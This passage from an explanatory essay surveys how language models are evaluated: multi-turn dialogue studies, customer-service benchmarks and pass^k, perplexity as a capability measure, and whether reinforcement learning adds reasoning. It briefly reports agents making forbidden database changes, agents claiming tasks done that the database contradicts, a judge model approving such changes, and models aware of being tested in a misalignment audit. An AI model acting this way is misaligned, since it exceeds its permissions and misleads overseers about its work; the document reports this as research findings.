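| Model alone | 0.318 | 0.272 | 1.000 |
| Model writes out the full state first | 0.353 | 0.328 | 0.503 |
| The same, with ten examples in the prompt | 0.393 | 0.363 | 0.523 |
| Separate trained state tracker | 0.549 | 0.372 | 0.654 |
| Controller | 0.621 | 0.371 | 0.965 |
| Query built from the correct state | 0.983 | 0.423 | not reported |

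The controller nearly doubled the share of exact queries, but a traditional separate tracker did just as well on task success. The tracker introduced more errors, spoiling about a third of the queries that the model had already got right. In the last row, the queries were almost always correct, but the models still completed only 42% of tasks, so most of their failures had other causes, such as choosing the wrong kind of service or handling the results badly. These are fairly small open models, and the results may not carry over to the strongest commercial ones.

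### Instructions that arrive a piece at a time

Larger models also do worse when they have to assemble a request from several messages. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split each of 600 complete instructions into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one at a time. In one problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long it takes to have 60. Eight melt each hour, so Jay gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. But the simulated user mentions the melting last, so a model that answers before then will get three hours instead of five.

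Across 15 models and six kinds of task, the average score was 39% lower when the instruction came in pieces over several turns than when it came all at once. Putting all the pieces in a single message preserved 95% of the original performance, so rewording the instruction explains little of the drop. The models could usually do the task, but not reliably. Over ten runs of each conversation, their near-best results fell by only 16%, but the gap between their near-best and near-worst results more than doubled.

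Laban and Hayashi trace the problem mainly to early answers. The models guess the missing details, propose a full solution, and then rely on it too heavily when the user supplies the real details. A slot-filling system avoids such guesses because its policy keeps asking questions until every slot is filled. Repeating the user's earlier messages at every turn, a crude substitute for a dialogue state, raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 65.3, far below the 93.0 it achieved with a complete instruction.

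Newer models' scores fall less, but they still fall. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with five models in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*. On a scale from 0 to 100, scores fell by 14 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16 for Grok 4.5 and 19 for the older GPT-4o. They then replaced the models' earlier replies with the single word "Acknowledged" and had the models write the final answer again. On tasks with right and wrong answers, this fixed 303 of 595 failures but spoiled 195 of 1,329 successes. Scores rose by 22 points on tool-call tasks and fell by 13 on programming, probably because a program often builds on an earlier draft. A model's earlier replies can therefore cause errors, but they can also contain work it needs.

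In these tests, the user's goal stays the same and gradually becomes clear. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026), simulated users also changed details, as in the switch from Friday to Saturday, or moved on to a related task. Every conversation ended with the same request as the original single message, so the researchers could check the final answer automatically. Each kind of change occurred twice. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from GPT-5.5.

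| Conversation | Maths | Database queries | Web research | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one message | 99.0 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 86.0 |
| Details revealed gradually | 96.0 | 76.0 | 46.0 | 80.0 |
| Details changed | 97.0 | 77.0 | 61.0 | 90.0 |
| Task changed | 87.5 | 65.0 | 62.0 | 82.0 |
| All three | 80.5 | 71.0 | 57.0 | 80.0 |

Changing details did little harm to GPT-5.5's performance, which suggests that outdated values are a smaller problem for it than for the models in Dokme and Heck's study. Changing the task usually did more harm in maths and database work. The programming test had only 50 problems, so the drop from 86% to 80% amounts to three problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro's programming score fell even less, from 86% to 84%.

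Tack and colleagues separated two possible causes. After each message, they asked GPT-5.1 what the user currently wanted. It was right at least 96% of the time when details had been added or changed, but only 82% after two changes of task. They also gave GPT-5.5 a correct summary of the current request at every turn. On database queries after a change of task, this raised its accuracy from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% when it received a single message. An accurate state record therefore helps, but the rest of the transcript can still lower the model's accuracy.

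The severity of the problem varies. In *MIRAGE* (2026), which tests whether assistants can still use evidence from earlier in a long conversation, GPT-5 kept 94% of its initially correct answers as the history grew, while open models degraded much more. Giving a model a search tool doesn't remove the problem. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that every retrieval method it tested did worse when the question arrived in pieces, partly because the pieces led to different search results. In programming, *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six models over eight rounds of changing requirements. Depending on the model, 40% to 73% of the programs lost some behaviour that had worked earlier.

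### Success on every attempt

A customer service agent has to reach the right result, follow the company's rules and do so for every customer. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests this by having one language model play the customer and another act as the agent. Each task specifies the customer's identity, history and preferences and the rules the agent must follow (*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, 2026). The first version had 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks (*How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy*, 2025). At the end, a program compares the database with the correct final state, so an agent that confirms a refund gets no credit if the refund isn't in the database.

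The benchmark also measures consistency with a score called pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds on all of k separate attempts at a task:

pass^k = average of pᵏ over all tasks

where p is the agent's chance of success on one attempt at a given task. Suppose one agent has a 90% chance of success on every task, and another always succeeds on 90% of the tasks and always fails on the rest. Both have a pass^1 of 90%. But the first agent's pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or 43%, while the second agent's is still 90%. The second is easier to use safely, because a company can find the tasks it fails and give them to people.

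Since nobody knows p exactly, researchers estimate pass^k from repeated runs. If c of n runs succeed, the estimate for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. For example, an agent that succeeds in seven of eight runs gets 21/28, or 75%, for k = 2 and zero for k = 8.

In 2024, GPT-4o completed fewer than half the tasks, and its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%. Later models do much better on single attempts. *τ-Voice* reports that GPT-5 with reasoning completed 85% of 278 text-based tasks from a later version of the benchmark. Its pass^8 could be anywhere from 27%, if it had the same chance of success on every task, to 85%, if it always failed the same hard tasks. Agents that spoke with the customer completed only 31% to 51% of the tasks, even with clear audio.

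Sierra (2026), the company that developed the benchmark, has made it harder as models have improved. It added a version in June 2025 in which the customer can also take actions, and one in March 2026 that covers voice conversations and large collections of company documents. Sierra reports that the best pass^1 was about 37 percent on the new banking tasks, which require an agent to find the relevant rules in such a collection.

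Other recent tests also check the records an agent leaves behind. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Cao, 2026) tested 16 systems on 555 customer management tasks. An agent passes a task only if it meets every condition, and the systems passed 64% to 84% of the tasks. *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed* (Kundu, 2026) introduces Microsoft's ThinkingBox, which tests whether an agent can succeed 20 times in a row. An agent with a 97% chance of success on each attempt would do so only 54% of the time.

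### Language models inside explicit rules

Many developers combine the two designs. *Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning* (Bocklisch, Werkmeister and colleagues, 2024) describes a system from the software company Rasa in which a language model translates the conversation into commands, such as starting a booking or setting a slot. Ordinary code then carries out the commands and decides what happens next, so the model can interpret an unusual sentence but can't skip a required step, such as the deposit for a large party. In the paper's experiments, this approach took much less development work than building a system with predefined intents, and it handled complex conversations that are extremely difficult for those systems.

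PyTOD, the system from Coca and colleagues, keeps its state as a short program. When a user asks to fly to San Diego on the 7th, the language model might write a line that sets "to_city" to San Diego and omit the date. The surrounding software executes the line and finds that the airline's service has no slot with that name. The software then has a language model choose the matching slot from a list, and the model picks "destination_city". The software also recorded that the system had just asked for the date, so it detects that the date is missing and has a language model find it in the conversation. Each turn adds a few lines rather than rebuilding the whole state, which leaves fewer chances to miscopy an old value. PyTOD tracked the dialogue state on SGD more accurately than any earlier system.

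The evidence for rules is strongest where an agent changes something. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 conversations on τ²-bench, the second version of the benchmark, and recorded every change to the database. Without extra safeguards, the agent made a forbidden change in 11.1% of conversations. Im tested two detection methods on 11 conversations with a forbidden change. A language model judge approved at least 10 of them, even when it had the company's rules. A simple program that checked whether the database should have changed, and whether it did, caught all 11. However, the program must be told in advance whether a change is allowed, which is easier in a benchmark than with a real customer.

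Extra checks can also fail. Im added steps to verify the agent's actions, correct them or stop the conversation safely, but they didn't significantly reduce forbidden changes. The steps rejected valid requests because they worked from a summary that left out the order's status and the fact that the customer had proved their identity. As in a pipeline, a check that receives incomplete information makes mistakes however good its rule is.

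With a current model, it makes more sense to keep explicit rules for payments, bookings and refunds than the old modules for interpreting what the user wrote. Bolshinsky and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which people often found a GPT-4 system's replies more helpful and natural than those of a fully trained pipeline, although GPT-4 had no training for the task. In Dokme and Heck's experiments, asking a model to write out the whole state raised task success overall but made about half of the previously correct queries wrong. GPT-5.1 identified changed details almost perfectly without a separate tracker. A small or cheap model may still benefit from one. The tracker in the table had only 60 million parameters, less than 1% of the size of the models it assisted, and it raised their average task success from 27% to 37%.

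## How confusing the systems distorts judgements of capability

People can misjudge a model's capability by observing one system and drawing a conclusion about another. Someone who asks a base model a question and gets more questions back may conclude that the model doesn't know the answer. Someone who watches a chat assistant solve a hard problem may credit pre-training alone, while a sceptic may insist that the assistant can't have solved it because it only predicts words.

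### Asking a model about a sentence, or reading its probabilities

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model has learned that "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" is correct and that the version with "is" is wrong. The researcher can ask the model which sentence is better English, or compare the probabilities it assigns to the two sentences. If the model gives "are" a probability of 0.06 after "The keys to the cabinet" and "is" a probability of 0.01, it passes the second test regardless of how it answers the question.

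In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023), Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy compared asking a model questions about language with measuring the probabilities it assigns to text. They tested models from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families on predicting words, judging which of two words was more plausible, and choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair. The models' answers were generally less accurate than their probabilities, and the two agreed less as the question moved further from plain next-word prediction. Hu and Levy concluded that a bad answer to a question about language doesn't prove that a model lacks the linguistic knowledge.

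To answer the question, the model has to interpret "better English", compare two sentences in its context and produce the right label. A base model also has to treat the text as something that needs an answer. But this extra demand can't explain the whole gap, because most of the models in the study had already received some training in following instructions.

The choice of method led to opposite conclusions from the same sentences. In 2023, Vittoria Dentella, Fritz Günther and Evelina Leivada asked several models whether each of 80 English sentences was grammatically correct. The models tended to answer yes to everything, and the researchers concluded that the models failed to distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (2024), Hu and colleagues reanalysed the sentences using the probabilities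 the models assigned to them. By this measure, the models were highly accurate, and their probabilities also reflected finer differences in how acceptable people found the sentences.

These results come from models that are now old. Siyuan Song, Hu and Kyle Mahowald tested 21 open models in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), and both asking the models and comparing their probabilities gave high accuracy. The researchers still found no sign that a model's answers drew on special access to its own probabilities, because the probabilities of another model with very similar knowledge predicted the answers about as well. Asking had become a decent test of grammar, but it was still not equivalent to measuring probabilities.

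Hu and Michael Frank applied an idea from child psychology in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024). A child can fail a reasoning test because the instructions are confusing, and a model may have similar trouble. Hu and Frank gave models the same problems in a harder and an easier format. In the reasoning tests, the model had to either write the answer or just give the right answer a higher probability than a wrong one. In the language tests, Hu and Frank either asked the model a question or read its probabilities directly. Models did better in the easier formats, and the difference was largest for models with fewer parameters and less training.

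Part of the difference in the reasoning tests may come from guessing. A model with no relevant ability will almost never write the correct number, but it will choose the right one of two options about half the time. The gap between its two scores would be about 50 percentage points, and it would shrink as the model learned to write correct answers. The grammar test avoids this problem because both of its formats involve a choice between two sentences.

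Probabilities can also mislead. A sentence may be more probable because its words are common, so researchers compare pairs of sentences that differ as little as possible. Knowledge that appears only in the probabilities also doesn't help a customer who needs an answer. A poor reply is good evidence about the set-up that produced it, but weak evidence about what the weights contain.

### People against models at next-token prediction

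In 2022, language models were still worse than people at most tasks people cared about, such as answering questions and writing code. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested people on the task that base models are trained to do, and published the results as *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*. In one experiment, people read web text and guessed each next token, and were right about 30% of the time. In the other, they judged how likely the real next token was compared with an alternative, and the researchers used these judgements to estimate a human perplexity. People did worse in both experiments than GPT-3 Ada, the smallest GPT-3 model OpenAI then offered.

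The participants had little practice, and tokens include word fragments and punctuation that people don't normally try to guess. People also find it hard to put numbers on probabilities, so the perplexity estimate may understate how well they predict. They would probably have improved with more training, but it is unclear whether they would have caught up with the models.

Still, Ada was a poor substitute for a person at answering questions. The loss rewards a model for predicting every token, including whether a writer will choose "big" or "large", which a person doesn't need to predict to understand the text. A model could therefore be better than people at prediction while being much worse at nearly everything they wanted it to do. Someone who saw only Ada's answers would have underestimated how well it predicted text, and someone who saw only its predictions would have expected better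 answers.

### OpenAI's published losses

Base models have become much better predictors since then. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the log-perplexity, or average loss per token, of the company's base models since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) describes the test text as a fixed set of held-out data from OpenAI's codebase. Because the code is private, the models are unlikely to have memorised it. OpenAI's staff had long relied on this test. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes their joke that "a model is its monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code).

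overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists rounded figures of 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. More exact figures for later models appear in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. The table converts them to perplexities and adds scores from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, and the public scores come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

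| Model | Log-perplexity of base model | Perplexity | Anthropic's version of ECI | Public ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | – | 118.6 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | – | 125.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 2.47 | 127 | 128.3 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 2.47 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 137 | 137.2 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 2.46 | 149 | 146.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.14 | 176.4 | – |

Small differences in perplexity accumulate over a long text. GPT-4 has a perplexity of about 2.5, and a model with a loss of 0.76 has a perplexity of about 2.1. Over 1,000 tokens, the second model's loss, which is lower by 0.15 per token, makes the actual text about 10⁶⁵ times more probable and reduces its compressed size from roughly 1,310 bits to 1,100.

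An average also doesn't show which predictions improved. Suppose one token in 50 depends on solving a problem, such as working out what value a function should return. If a model raises its probability for those tokens from 0.01 to 0.5 and changes nothing else, its average loss falls by 0.078, about half the difference between GPT-4 and the 0.76 model. Making every token 8% more probable, including the brackets and indentation, would reduce the loss by the same amount, but the first improvement would matter far more to someone who wanted a program written.

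### Pachocki's case for loss

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that the many techniques in modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. If that is right, the predictor's loss measures something more basic than any test of a particular skill. According to the summary in *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), benchmarks stop being useful once models score near the top, whereas perplexity has stayed informative. Developers can also measure perplexity before reinforcement learning begins, which could give them early warning of new abilities.

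Pachocki also links particular losses to particular abilities. Step-by-step reasoning became productive at about GPT-4's level, and major advances in mathematics and cybersecurity came after losses fell below 0.8. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70 (perplexities of 1.97 and 2.01). Pachocki proposes that AI companies agree not to pass certain limits until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

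The abilities did appear in that order as loss fell, but OpenAI could match them to losses only afterwards. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the scale. The expectation for 0.68 to 0.70 will be a better test, although "transformative" is so vague that people could dispute the result.

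### GPT-4o and o3

GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same base loss, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's version of the index and o3 scores 149. These scores come from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a reply to Pachocki in which Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), set OpenAI's losses beside Anthropic's scores. Lorica (2026) repeats the scores in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* without giving their source.

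Epoch's public scores give a slightly smaller gap of 18.4 points, which is still far outside the margin of error. Epoch's range for GPT-4o ends at 130.6, and its range for o3 starts at 143.9. For comparison, 20 points separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, from GPT-5, released in August 2025.

Most of the gain came from training o3 to reason at length before answering, and from letting it do so in the tests. The base loss can't reflect either change, because it measures how well a model predicts existing text, with one forward pass per token. Overfeed.news lists a statement by OpenAI that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce perplexity. The index measures how often the finished system answers correctly.

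The same thing happened on a larger scale between 2023 and 2025. As thezvi points out, OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, so the company's progress came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. It would have been wrong to credit pre-training with the improvement. Someone who assumed that a product could do only what its base model's predictions suggested would have expected almost no improvement.

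But post-training depends on what pre-training provides. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) writes that pre-training gives a model knowledge, post-training lets it use that knowledge, and the surrounding software lets it apply the knowledge to tasks. This is a helpful first approximation, though researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning only gives access to what the model learned in pre-training.

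### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool and objects mainly to using it as a limit. A cap on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 scores 12 points higher on Anthropic's index. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, measured on different data from OpenAI's, but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. A low loss is therefore good evidence that a model is capable, but a product built on a model with a high loss isn't necessarily weak.

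A developer could also make a model's loss look worse on purpose, and customers would not notice. According to 机器之心's account, Kaplan mentions doing this by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pre-training, adding other training objectives or switching to text diffusion. Vladimir Ivanov gives an extreme example in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*: a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could have any level of capability.

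Kaplan also worries that a cap would push companies towards small base models with much heavier reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can amplify bad behaviour. In an automated audit of four recent Claude models, those with stronger base models behaved better, with misalignment scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This is weak evidence, as Kaplan acknowledges, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested.

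These objections weaken the idea of a single limit more than they weaken the idea that loss measures something important. Pachocki's proposal also allows measurements other than loss. A measure that ignores post-training is useful for explaining why a product improved, because it isolates the contribution of pre-training.

### How much improvement happens at a fixed loss?

Ivanov estimated how much the rest of the process contributes, using 19 open-weight reasoning models. They ranged from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters and came out between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured each base model's log-perplexity on text from after all the models' training data ended, and adjusted it so that different ways of splitting text into tokens would not affect the result. A linear model then predicted the public ECI score of each finished model from two things:

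ECI ≈ a + b × log-perplexity + c × release date

The coefficient c is the yearly rise in scores among models with the same base loss. Ivanov estimated it at 6.9 points. That is 52% (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) of the best open-weight models' total improvement of 13.3 points a year. The formula fits the scores well (R² = 0.90).

Roughly half of the recent improvement in open-weight models happened without any improvement in base loss. Post-training may not have caused all of that half, because the release date is a proxy for everything that changed over time, including longer reasoning when the models are used and training data closer to the benchmarks. Post-training may also have contributed to the other half, if companies with better base models also tend to do better post-training. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models, or whether it would hold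 if companies could no longer reduce base loss and instead put all their effort into post-training.

### A faster fall in loss, without a faster rise in scores

Cotra and Denain, who work at the AI evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's losses. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. Going from 0.90 to 0.76 would take more than six years at the earlier rate and eleven months at the later one. The ratio depends on how the lines are drawn, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten times.

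Capability scores show no such break in 2026, when ECI and METR's own index kept rising at about the same rate as before. Conversely, Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, in the middle of the long period when OpenAI's loss hardly moved.

METR researchers offered a possible explanation on 5 December. They suggest that models also differ in how well they use many output tokens, such as when reasoning at length, and that improving this skill can raise benchmark scores while base loss stays flat. The gains in OpenAI's models may have come mostly from longer and better reasoning in 2024 and 2025, with better base models contributing more in 2026, so total progress looked steady. This explanation is plausible, but it is still a hypothesis in a lightly reviewed research note. There is also no reason to expect a given drop in loss to always add the same number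 of points to the index.

The break may have an ordinary cause. The pseudonymous writer gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then caught up in about March 2026 by applying the research accumulated in that time to a new base model. This would explain why the change was so abrupt, and it fits Anthropic's figures reasonably well. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but that the change was less clear, partly because its loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was flat.

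Some of the pattern could come from the measurement. thezvi suggests that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokeniser, the software that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a model's total loss on a file is 250, its average loss per token is 1.00 when the tokeniser splits the file into 250 tokens and 1.25 when it splits it into 200, even though the model predicts the file equally well in both cases. thezvi also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact, and that OpenAI admits the test set is small.

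A test on code may also exaggerate newer models' general progress, because they train on more code. For a similar reason, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compares models trained on different data by their scores on ten benchmarks rather than their loss on a fixed dataset. For the open models, however, Ivanov found strong correlations between perplexities on code, web text and a mixture of other material, and switching between them hardly changed the estimate of 52%.

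### Does reinforcement learning add reasoning ability?

The strongest argument for crediting the base model with a reasoning model's success comes from letting it try many times. Researchers use a score called pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct:

pass@k = average of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ over all problems

where p is the chance of success on one attempt. This is much more lenient than pass^k, the score for customer service agents described earlier, which requires every attempt to succeed. If two of eight attempts at a problem are correct, the estimate of pass@4 is

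1 − C(6, 4) / C(8, 4) = 1 − 15/70 = 0.79

because 15 of the 70 possible groups of four contain only wrong answers. The estimate of pass^4 from the same attempts is zero.

Suppose a test has seven easy problems and three hard ones. A base model solves each easy problem 40% of the time and each hard one 2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves each easy problem 90% of the time and never solves a hard one.

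| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| 16 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

The trained model solves more than twice as many problems as the base model when each gets one attempt. With 256 attempts, the base model solves every problem, while the trained model stays at 70% because it no longer produces the rare solutions to the hard problems.

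Yang Yue and colleagues found curves like these in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They compared open base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models scored higher when k was small, but the base models overtook them when k was large. The base models also gave reasonably high probability to the trained models' solutions. They concluded that this kind of training mostly made a model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce, and narrowed the range of problems it could solve. Training on a stronger model's solutions could add new solutions.

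One reply is that a correct final answer doesn't require correct reasoning. Answers in the AIME, a mathematics competition often used as a benchmark, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program guessing at random would have a 23% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues checked some of the base models' reasoning by hand and found valid solutions to most of the hard problems they examined. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), Xumeng Wen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful only if its final answer was correct and a language model also judged its reasoning correct. On that measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model for every number of attempts they tested. The result depends on how well the judging model recognises bad reasoning.

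In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer and on more varied tasks than earlier studies had. It did better than its base model even at large k, including on some tasks where the base model failed on every attempt. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Lifan Yuan and colleagues used invented string operations, so the model could not have already seen the answers. One operation might reverse a word and another might repeat it, so that together they turn "cat" into "tactac". Once a model knew the separate operations, reinforcement learning on pairs taught it to combine them, including in longer combinations it had not practised. Further next-token training on the same problems did not have this effect.

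These findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. For *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue trained models from scratch on artificial reasoning problems. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only when pre-training had left room for improvement and the practice problems were just beyond what the model could already do reliably. When the problems were too easy, it mostly improved consistency, and when they were too hard, the model had no successes to reward. Most of the experiments in this dispute used small open models, and leading companies' training runs are far larger, so a finding that reinforcement learning added little to a 7-billion-parameter model in 2025 is weak evidence of what it adds to a frontier model now.

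The dispute also depends on what it means for a base model to "already" have an ability. Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so any base model would eventually produce any proof given unlimited attempts. If the tokens in a 2,000-token proof have an average probability of 0.5, the model's chance of producing that exact proof is about 1 in 10⁶⁰². There may be many other valid proofs, but counting such a small chance as an existing ability would make the term meaningless. A claim about hidden ability needs to specify a limit on the number of attempts, and the answer can depend on that limit.

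The number of attempts a test should allow depends on how the model will be used. Someone asking a medical question gets one reply and may not be able to tell whether it is wrong, so the relevant score is pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt. A mathematician with a proof checker can run thousands of attempts and keep any proof that passes. For this use, a success rate of one in 256 could be valuable, and a model that has become more reliable but less varied may be worse. A model can also fail 256 times on a problem it can sometimes solve. If its success rate is one in a thousand, this will happen 77% of the time.

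### What an evaluation has to specify

A claim such as "the model can do this" leaves out most of what determines the result. A careful evaluation has to specify the weights, including whether they come from a base or post-trained model. GPT-4o and o3 show how little can be concluded from the base loss alone. The evaluation also has to specify the exact prompt and chat template, since a few examples in the prompt can raise a score without changing the weights, as they did for GPT-3.

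Sampling settings matter most when a model gets several attempts at each problem. At a low temperature, a model may give nearly the same answer 256 times, and pass@256 will be barely higher than pass@1. At a higher temperature, it may find more solutions but get fewer right on the first try. Comparing two models at the same temperature can also be unfair if post-training has made one model's answers less varied. The limit on output length also affects scores, since a reasoning model that runs out of tokens before it reaches an answer gets no credit for its partial work.

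Tools change what a test measures. If a model multiplies 3,847 by 6,219 without help, a correct answer of 23,924,493 is evidence about its arithmetic. With a calculator, the same answer shows that it copied the numbers correctly and used the tool when it was needed. Both are abilities of the product, but only unaided arithmetic is an ability of the network alone. A report should also state how many attempts the system had, and whether it needed one success or success every time. A program or person that chose the best attempt is part of the system being tested.

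Evaluators have started to include some of these details in the names of the systems they score. Epoch's list has separate labels for reasoning settings, such as "GPT-5.2 (xhigh)" and "Claude Opus 4.5 (32k thinking)". Comparisons between companies are still often uneven. On Anthropic's chart, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 and GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4, but 机器之心 notes that Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one. The three-point difference could therefore come from the weights, the set-up or both.

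## How confusing the systems distorts judgements of reliability

People who read a fluent reply tend to assume what they would if a person had written it: that someone checked the fact, would give the same answer tomorrow, could explain how they reached it, and is available to answer questions. The network and the software around it justify some of these assumptions much better than others, and readers can rarely tell which from the wording of the reply.

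### Was the fact looked up?

Pre-training rewards a model for matching its training text, whether or not the text is true. Suppose 30% of the passages about goldfish memory repeat the myth that goldfish forget everything within seconds, and 70% correctly say they remember things for weeks or months. If nothing in the context shows what kind of document it is, a base model that predicts the text as well as possible will give the myth a probability of 0.3. At temperature 1, it will state the myth in about three out of ten samples.

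A more truthful model would predict the text less accurately. If it gave the myth a probability of only 0.01, its average loss at the deciding word would be 1.39 instead of 0.61. Always choosing the more probable version would give the truth here, but it would give the myth every time if the myth made up 70% of the passages.

The probability that the ideal model assigns to the myth also depends on context. Suppose half the passages come from reference works, where 10% repeat the myth, and half from casual posts, where 50% do. The overall share is still 30%, but a question phrased like a forum post moves the probability towards 50%, and one phrased like an encyclopaedia entry moves it towards 10%. Post-training reduces errors of this kind, especially for well-known misconceptions.

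In everyday use, a hallucination is a plausible falsehood, but some research defines the term without reference to truth. *Innovation* (2026) explains that a 2024 framework by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala defines a fact as any statement that the source of the training documents can produce. A model trained on Wikipedia then hallucinates only when it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia. A true statement missing from the training documents would count as a hallucination, while repeating the goldfish myth would not if the documents contain it.

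### Why flawless text would still lead to errors

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that a base model would make false statements even if its training text contained none. Their proof turns a text generator into a classifier. To test whether a statement is valid, check whether the model gives it a probability above a cut-off. If this test often fails, the model must also generate errors:

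error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V| / |E| − δ

|V| is the number of valid statements and |E| is the number of plausible wrong ones. The misclassification rate comes from a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors, and a statement is classified as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above this cut-off and their real share of the text. It should be small after pre-training, since base models are usually well calibrated.

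If a person's birthday is missing from the corpus, one date is right, 364 are wrong, and no pattern distinguishes the right one, so a calibrated model gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the test rejects every date and misclassifies all the valid statements, which are half the total. The formula then gives a minimum error rate of 2 × 0.5 − 1/364 − 0, or 99.7%, and a random date is indeed wrong 99.7% of the time. A model can easily tell correct spelling from incorrect, so for spelling the formula allows an error rate near zero.

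Kalai and colleagues estimate how many such people there are with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a corpus states 1,000 birthdays, and 200 of those statements are about people whose birthday appears only once. In more text of the same kind, roughly 20% of the birthday statements would be about people whose birthdays were not in the corpus. A base model should therefore get at least about 20% of the birthdays in such text wrong. It will seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because so many documents state it.

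Other errors occur because the model is poorly suited to the task. A trigram model uses only "out of" to continue both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". If it has to choose between "her mind" and "his mind", it is wrong at least half the time on average. Transformers avoid this mistake but make others. DeepSeek-V3 receives "DEEPSEEK" as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. When Kalai and colleagues asked it ten times how many Ds the word contains, it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out letter by letter and answered 1.

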